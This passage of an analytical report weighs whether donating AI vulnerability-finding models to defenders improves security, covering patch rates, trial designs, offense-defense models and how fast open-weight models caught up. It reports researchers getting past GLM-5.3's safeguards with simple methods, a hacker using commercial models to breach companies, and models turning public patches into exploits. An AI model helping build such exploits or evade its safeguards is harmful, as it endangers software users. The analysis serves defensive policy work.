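The ledger had gaps at first. In June, Garrity pointed out that it omitted the FreeBSD flaw, the only finding in Anthropic's launch material with a CVE number. That flaw has since appeared on the dashboard. Garrity also counted ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline but still secret. Readers can repeat most of his checks, which is a strong argument for publishing such a ledger.

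A matching hash proves only that Anthropic had a text at a certain time, not that the flaw was serious, that a particular model found it or that nobody else knew about it. The ledger covers only Anthropic's own scans, so it can't be used to check the 129,000 from Glasswing. Partners could publish hashes of their own findings without helping attackers, but the hashes would be useful only once the partners revealed the details.

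### A trial that could show cause

Even a perfect count of patches would not show what a gift achieved, because some of the flaws would have been fixed without it. Comparing projects that received help with projects that didn't is also misleading. Projects that sign up probably have more active maintainers, who would fix flaws faster anyway.

A donor could solve this by offering scans in random order. Suppose 400 open-source projects apply and the donor can handle only 200 in the first six months. Half of them have to wait, so a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first, and it makes the two groups similar except for chance differences. Projects that share maintainers should be drawn together, since helping one would affect the others. The donor should also keep the waiting list private, because attackers could use it to find projects that nobody had scanned yet.

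Counting known flaws after six months would be unfair to the first group, because scanning reveals flaws that stay hidden in the waiting group. But open-source projects keep old versions of their code, so when the waiting projects get their turn, the donor can have the same model scan their code as it stood on the first day of the trial and check which of those flaws have since disappeared. If the waiting group had got rid of 15% without help and the first group had repaired 40%, the scans would account for the difference of 25 percentage points. Scanning the waiting group later also avoids the ethical problem of finding a serious flaw at the start and keeping it from the maintainer for the sake of the experiment.

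Evaluators would compare all the projects randomly assigned to early scans with all those assigned to wait, including projects whose maintainers ignored the reports. Excluding those projects would again skew the comparison toward the most active maintainers.

A similar lottery could test whether engineers speed up repairs. Every project would get reports, and half of them, chosen at random, would also get a week of an engineer's time. For a comparison of two proportions p₁ and p₂, a common rule for the number of findings needed in each group is

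n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If help doubled the share of findings patched from Anthropic's current 12.4% to 24.8%, n would be about 150. The trial would need more findings than that because findings in the same project aren't independent. In the worst case, where each project fixed either all of its findings or none, the trial would need about 150 projects per group. That is still feasible for Anthropic, which has sent reports to 680 projects.

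Attacks are much harder to study because they are rare. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 2 of the 442 CVE records it attributes to Anthropic, or 0.45%. A trial would need roughly 10,400 flaws in each group to detect a drop by half, to about 0.23%, but Anthropic has reported only about 5,100 in total. Repair time is therefore the more practical measure, although a faster repair matters only if it prevents an attack.

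Utilities would need a different measure. If a programme such as OpenAI's pilot has more applicants than places, the organisers could choose participants by lottery. Six months later, they could compare how many control systems are still reachable from the open internet at the utilities that got places and at those that did not. Researchers can check that from outside, so the result would not depend on what the donor or the utility chose to report.

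### Who could do the checking

The open letter that OpenAI published in August 2026 contains a few ideas about measurement and makes separate requests to four groups. Every organisation should treat cyber defence as urgent, fix its worst weaknesses and verify the results. Security companies should test defences continually against frontier models and give hands-on help to operators of critical infrastructure. Governments should pay for defence where essential services lack staff or money, expand trusted access, and "impose costs on attackers". AI companies should provide access, "significant funding", training and support.

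The signatories want progress measured by how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks, and whether fixes work. These are much better measures than the number of flaws found. But the signatories include them in their requests to security companies and their technology partners. They ask AI companies only to invest in "verified fixes" and share what they learn.

TechInformed notes that the letter contains no deadlines, binding duties or sums of money, and that some signatories used it to draw attention to their own products. The password manager 1Password, for example, pointed to its integrations with AI tools. OpenAI named a sum a week later, but it did not promise to report on any of the letter's three measures.

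In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and public institutions, might be the ideal home for projects like Glasswing "in the medium term". Anthropic was proposing that the body run the work, but it could also help audit it. It could collect usage figures from several donors in confidence, publish the totals and organise the lotteries. It would also have less reason than a donor to favour future customers. So far, Anthropic has launched its August fund and its October Cyber Mission under its own management.

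An outside audit would be quicker to arrange than a new institution. OpenAI has already let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit groups that study AI risks, independently assess the Hugging Face breach, which is a more embarrassing subject. Checking a pledge would require less access. An accounting firm could compare the credits issued with the billing records, calculate the average discount and ask a random sample of recipients whether they had received what the company claimed. It would not need to see any unpatched flaws.

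## Whether donations shift the balance between attackers and defenders

Donated models make software safer if defenders use them to remove flaws before attackers find and exploit the same ones. In theory, defenders should have the advantage in the long run if they fix most of the flaws they find, but in open-source software they are still far from doing so. Less than five months after Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview, attackers could download a roughly comparable model. By then, maintainers had probably patched only about one in nine of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

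Researchers usually call the attacker-defender balance the "offense-defense balance", but they use the term for several different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several of these, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of an attack. The paper argues that working out which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the goal is to help defenders either way. A fair test of a donation is therefore whether defenders are better off than they would have been without it, since they could lose ground to attackers even in a year when donations helped them a lot.

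### What happens when both sides search harder

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They compare defence to a wall along a border. Attackers can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as useful.

Their model of software follows the same logic. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. Attackers can use a flaw only if defenders have missed it. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day, because the developers have had zero days to fix it. If both sides find flaws at random, defenders miss a share of (N − D)/N, so the number of zero-days attackers can expect is

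A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them equally hard. If each side finds 10 flaws, attackers get 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, attackers get 25, and if each finds 90, they get 9 again. Extra searching by both sides helps attackers until each has found half the flaws, and after that it helps defenders.

A donation raises D but does not change A, at least until attackers get an equally good model. Defenders benefit from the start, though perhaps not by much. If attackers find only 10 of the 100 flaws, defenders have to find 10 more, on average, to remove one zero-day. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, weighed the costs and benefits of looking for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe summarise the argument as saying that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so defensive searching barely reduces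 the attackers' supply.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw becomes useless to attackers as soon as defenders find it. If defenders fix only a share q of the flaws they find, extending the formula gives attackers an expected A × (N − qD)/N usable flaws. If both sides search equally hard, the turning point moves from N/2 to N/(2q). When q is less than one half, the turning point is larger than N, so attackers keep gaining until both sides have found every flaw.

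Maintainers have patched 12.4% of the findings Anthropic has reported to them, as far as the company knows. At that rate, more searching by both sides would favour attackers, however much they searched. A company that fixes its own code can patch well over half of the findings. The same model could therefore help defenders at a large software maker while helping attackers against a neglected open-source library.

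The formula also assumes that what one side finds is unrelated to what the other finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, because each fix is then more likely to remove a flaw that attackers have. They suggested in 2019 that highly optimised tools might produce more overlap than people working in their own ways. This may now be happening, since Calif and Wiz independently found the same critical flaw in PHP. VulnCheck also counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in early September and 1,670 in early November. That increase is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had just corrected its records and may have reported some flaws twice itself.

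The theory assumes that defenders take part. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations with weak security, points out that attackers obviously gain if they invest and defenders do not. A donation can at least help such organisations start investing.

Better defensive tools can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI may speed up offensive AI as well, and says that how to steer the balance towards safety is still an open question. Donors try to keep defenders' capabilities growing faster than attackers' by restricting who can use their strongest models.

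### Few flaws or many

Fixing a flaw hurts attackers only if they knew about it or would have found it. The best data on this come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND. A group of exploit developers, whom Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY, gave them records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They then checked how many of the underlying flaws other people had found and made public.

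In a typical 90-day period, others found 0.87% of the flaws in the collection. The figure was 5.76% for a typical year and 40% over all 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public, although a quarter lasted less than a year and a half.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders find a share D/N of the flaws attackers have. If the RAND figure measures that share, defenders found about 6% of all flaws in a year, far below the 50% at which more searching by both sides starts to favour defenders. This is a rough estimate from one group's records, which end years before language models could search code. Ablon and Bogart also suggest that exploit developers look for different flaws from those other researchers publish, and use different methods.

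There are two possible explanations for the low overlap between the flaws that different people find, and both can be true. Flaws may be so plentiful that two people rarely find the same one. In that case, when a patch fixes one flaw, attackers can soon find another. Or flaws may be very hard to find, so that a patch is a serious setback for an attacker who has found the flaw, but few attackers would have found it.

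The effect of donations may also depend on the software's age. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, modelled the market for zero-days with researchers from MIT and Harvard. According to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, the flaws found by attackers and defenders overlapped by 9% in young software and only 0.8% in mature software. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* concludes that paying for better search tools reduces attackers' stock of flaws more efficiently than paying for individual flaws. This supports donating models as search tools, but only while defenders have better ones than attackers.

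Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox that an earlier model's search had missed. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla is optimistic that flaws will run out, but this result doesn't show that few remain. Showing that would require equally good or better models to search the same code again and find fewer new flaws.

Donors could estimate how many flaws are left by comparing independent searches. If two teams each find 100 flaws in a program and 10 are the same, each team has found a tenth of the other's flaws. This suggests that each has found about a tenth of all the flaws, so the program has about 1,000 in total. The estimate is too low if both teams use similar models, because the models are likely to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

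The evidence so far suggests that large programs have plenty of flaws even after long searches. curl still had one of its worst flaws in years after its developers had fixed hundreds of bugs found with AI, and OSS-Fuzz kept finding bugs in projects it had tested for years. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favour defenders decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

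### Two illustrations

The first illustration shows why better searching adds little when few flaws get patched. Except for the 12.4% patch rate, the figures are invented. "Exposure" counts every flaw once for every user who has it, and treats all flaws as equally dangerous. If defenders find 80% of flaws, maintainers patch 12.4% of those and 70% of users install each patch, the share of exposure removed is

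0.80 × 0.124 × 0.70 ≈ 0.07, or 7%

| Scenario | Flaws found | Found flaws patched | Users who install the patch | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 12.4% | 70% | 7% |
| Better search | 95% | 12.4% | 70% | 8% |
| Better installation | 80% | 12.4% | 95% | 9% |
| More patching | 80% | 60% | 70% | 34% |

Because the three shares are multiplied, raising the smallest to 100% would increase the result most. Patching every flaw found would remove about eight times as much exposure as at the starting point, while finding every flaw would remove only 1.25 times as much.

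The 12.4% is also a high estimate, because it excludes candidates Anthropic has not yet reported. Using the 1.7% patch rate for all candidates would lower the exposure removed to about 1%. That is probably too low, since many of the unreported candidates will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms. Maintainers have also patched a larger share of the serious flaws, so the danger may have fallen by more than the exposure.

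The second illustration shows why the number of flaws matters. Suppose defenders remove each flaw with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. A system that started with one flaw then has a 95% chance of having no flaws left, but a system that started with twenty has only a 0.95^20 ≈ 36% chance. To raise that chance to 95%, defenders would have to remove each flaw with a probability of about 99.7%.

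In practice, the removals are correlated. An active maintainer may fix all twenty flaws, while none may be fixed in a neglected project. More than 36% of such systems would therefore end up with no flaws left, and the remaining flaws would be concentrated in the neglected projects, where attackers could look for them.

But attackers often need more than one flaw. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that any one path into the system is enough, but the attacker has to complete every step on it. Suppose a system has twenty separate paths and each requires two flaws. If each flaw independently has a 5% chance of surviving, the chance that both flaws on a path survive is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The chance that no path is open is then 0.9975^20, or about 95%.

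A second layer of protection therefore does as much for this system as raising the removal rate from 95% to 99.7%. This is a good reason to spend some donated computing power and engineers' time on designs that contain a break-in, as Anthropic's August fund allows. Ablon and Bogart similarly suggested in 2017 that defenders assume attackers will get in and design their systems to limit the damage.

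The calculations also support giving to the makers of widely used software. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) argues that attackers have had the advantage for decades and that reversing it will take measures that work across the whole internet. A fix in a browser that updates itself meets that standard, whereas an account for a single water utility does not, although it may matter a great deal to the utility's customers.

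### How long the head start lasted

The first serious rival to Mythos Preview arrived sooner than Anthropic had predicted in June. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed publishing its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers could therefore download it from about the end of August, less than five months after Glasswing began.

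Z.ai had used the delay to strengthen its safeguards, but they were still weak. In tests for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got around them with simple methods between 64% and 100% of the time, as reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They write that Glasswing gave defenders a head start over attackers with similarly capable models, but that "those models have now arrived." Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger of GLM-5.3. However, the research group Epoch AI later used the model to attack web browsers in an experiment and met no refusals.

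It is less clear that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites a test in which the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as Mythos Preview's 56. But in October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests to put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release, that would be January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared.

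The six-to-seven-month gap is an average over many tests, and other estimates are similar. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

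AISI treats this gap as the time defenders have to prepare. It did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly shorter. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. Attackers may spend less once they have an open-weight model, since a full attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the earlier closed models.

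The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open-weight models lag closed models by 5.7 months, based on work by Lyptus Research. Lyptus measured how long a human would need for the hacking tasks a model can do, and since 2024 that time has also doubled every 5.7 months. An attacker with the best open-weight model can therefore manage tasks about half as long as those a defender can manage with the best closed model.

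Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, which should have given defenders more time than usual. But an open-weight model nearly matched it at writing exploits in less than five months. Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5, did not keep its lead much longer. Anthropic released it in June, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model whose weights came out in November did about as well on three new simulated networks.

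Five months is short compared with the time repairs take. If maintainers patched flaws at a steady rate between Anthropic's May and November counts, they had fixed about 415 of roughly 3,700 reported findings by the end of August. Companies that searched their own software, such as Mozilla, had done much better.

Most recipients also had less than five months before attackers could download GLM-5.3. The organisations that Anthropic added in June had at most three. OpenAI pledged its $1 billion on 3 September, about a week after the model became available for download. OpenAI's recipients still have a lead because they get better models than any open-weight one, but they have to find and fix flaws while attackers are already searching for them with a capable model.

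Each new closed model can give defenders another lead over attackers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that such a lead disappears once a field approaches a performance ceiling, because the better model can then do little that the other can't. The balance then depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. In software it could favour defenders, because if both sides can find every flaw, defenders can fix them all, though they would have to patch far more than they do now.

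Attackers can also use closed models. Lawfare describes a hacker who used two of them, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks. Both models were less capable than Mythos Preview. Defenders' lead over attackers is therefore sometimes shorter than the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

### From a published patch to an exploit

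Donated models lead to more patches, and each patch can show attackers where a flaw was. Ablon and Bogart found that exploit developers took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a fully working exploit. Models can now do similar work in a day or two.

Ament, Edelman and Barry tested this for Epoch AI in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a security fix before the version that contains it reaches users. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build a malicious web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The model had only information that was available when each version of Firefox came out.

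GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power, and the fastest took 12 hours. In one case, the model used a fix for a memory error to find a way to read and change the browser's memory. Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the target file, so the model added more stages until the attack worked.

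Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, as in the two-flaw path in the second illustration. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. The discovery shows that Firefox still had at least one serious flaw months after the 271 fixes.

The $1,000 excludes much of the work. The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox tests, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome browser without producing a working attack. Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded, but they make no claim about how such models affect the overall balance between attackers and defenders.

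Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to. In tests described in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each attack turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The model also built eight working exploits from 18 patches for Firefox.

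Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to release updates faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, which may be too slow if an attacker needs only 12 hours. The danger lasts much longer for industrial controllers that operators can't patch for years. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI will favour defenders in the long run but leave people with old or slowly updated systems acutely vulnerable until then.

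The first illustration leaves out this effect. If maintainers patch 60% of the flaws found and 70% of users install each patch, 34% of the exposure disappears. Another 14% (0.80 × 0.60 × 0.30) belongs to users who have not installed a patch that attackers can now study. More patching is still the right aim, but users who have not installed a patch may be in more danger than before its release.

### What attackers have exploited

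More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic (November 2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. People have mostly discovered flaws that were already there, so the higher total does not mean that software has become twice as bad.

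The number of exploited flaws can rise even if their share of all flaws stays the same. At 1.4%, a total of 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 for the 2025 total. If the percentage stayed the same, attackers used about twice as many different flaws. The number of victims did not necessarily double, because one flaw in a popular product can do more harm than a hundred in obscure ones.

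The share also helps to show when publishing a patch could do more harm than good. Suppose attackers would find and use a certain flaw with probability h if nobody published a patch, and would exploit it with probability g after publication. If 30% of users do not install the patch, publishing it reduces the expected number of victims as long as

0.30 × g < h

If g is 1.4%, h only has to exceed 0.42%, which seems likely for many serious flaws. If models raised g to 20%, h would have to exceed 6%, slightly more than the share of flaws that others even found within a year in the RAND data. Rescorla's doubts would then be justified for software whose users are slow to update. However, attackers with better models will also find more flaws on their own, which raises h, and a patch continues to protect users who install it later.

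Attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities whose CVE records VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, fewer than the six or so expected at the general rate of 1.4%. The difference could be luck, since there would be about a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer even if the true rate for Anthropic's finds were also 1.4%. Many of the 442 are also recent, and attackers may exploit more of them later. Rescorla cites earlier research in which the total number of exploits grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, half of the first year's exploits come after the first three months.

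Even if the number of exploited flaws really is low, that could mean the programme succeeded or that it made no difference. Attackers might have used many of these flaws if patches had not reached users in time. Or they might have ignored them anyway, because the flaws were too hard to exploit, sat in software that few valuable targets run, or were less convenient than a stolen password. VulnCheck takes the figure as evidence against Anthropic's warnings about the danger, but it would also be low if the defence had succeeded.

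Ablon and Bogart point out that attacks using zero-days can be hard to detect, so an attacker who used one of the flaws before Anthropic found it may have gone unnoticed.

Evidence about attackers' costs could help show whether donations are working or making no difference. Ablon and Bogart wrote in 2017 that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, and that the price depended more on scarcity than on labour. If donations are making usable flaws scarcer, exploits for well-searched programs should become more expensive than exploits for similar, unsearched programs. Higher demand could also raise prices, so comparing programs would be more useful than tracking the overall trend.

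### Incidents so far

Schneier's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* discusses how the researchers Jason Healey and Tarang Jain assess the overall balance between attackers and defenders. They sort security statistics into those about threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and look at trends instead of single figures. Counts of flaws and patches are statistics about vulnerabilities, so a donor who wants to show that people are safer also needs evidence about threats and consequences.

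The threat seems to be getting worse. The hacker who broke into at least 14 companies worked alone. Lawfare reports that open-weight models are speeding up the work of expert attackers, though people cannot simply ask these models to run entire campaigns. In *A year to fix security*, the developer jyn goes further and argues that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 lets almost anyone with some savings run attacks continuously with little human involvement. jyn also credits Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak with doing "a lot of good" by getting flaws fixed before such attacks became possible.

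There is less evidence that the consequences are growing. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, says that more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He argues that this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. His point counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

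A month with few attacks is also weak evidence about whether donations work. Attackers may have needed time to learn how to use the model, or had enough success with older methods. A wave of attacks would not prove that donations had failed, because it might have been worse without them. Some attacks, perhaps including those on American water systems in July, don't need a software flaw, so using donated resources to search for flaws can't prevent them.

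In May, Anthropic warned that the period in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly "presents new risks". In October, it concluded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Anthropic sells security products, so it benefits if customers believe the danger is still high. But it was also admitting that its largest donation had fallen short, and the low patch rate and brief head start both support its conclusion.
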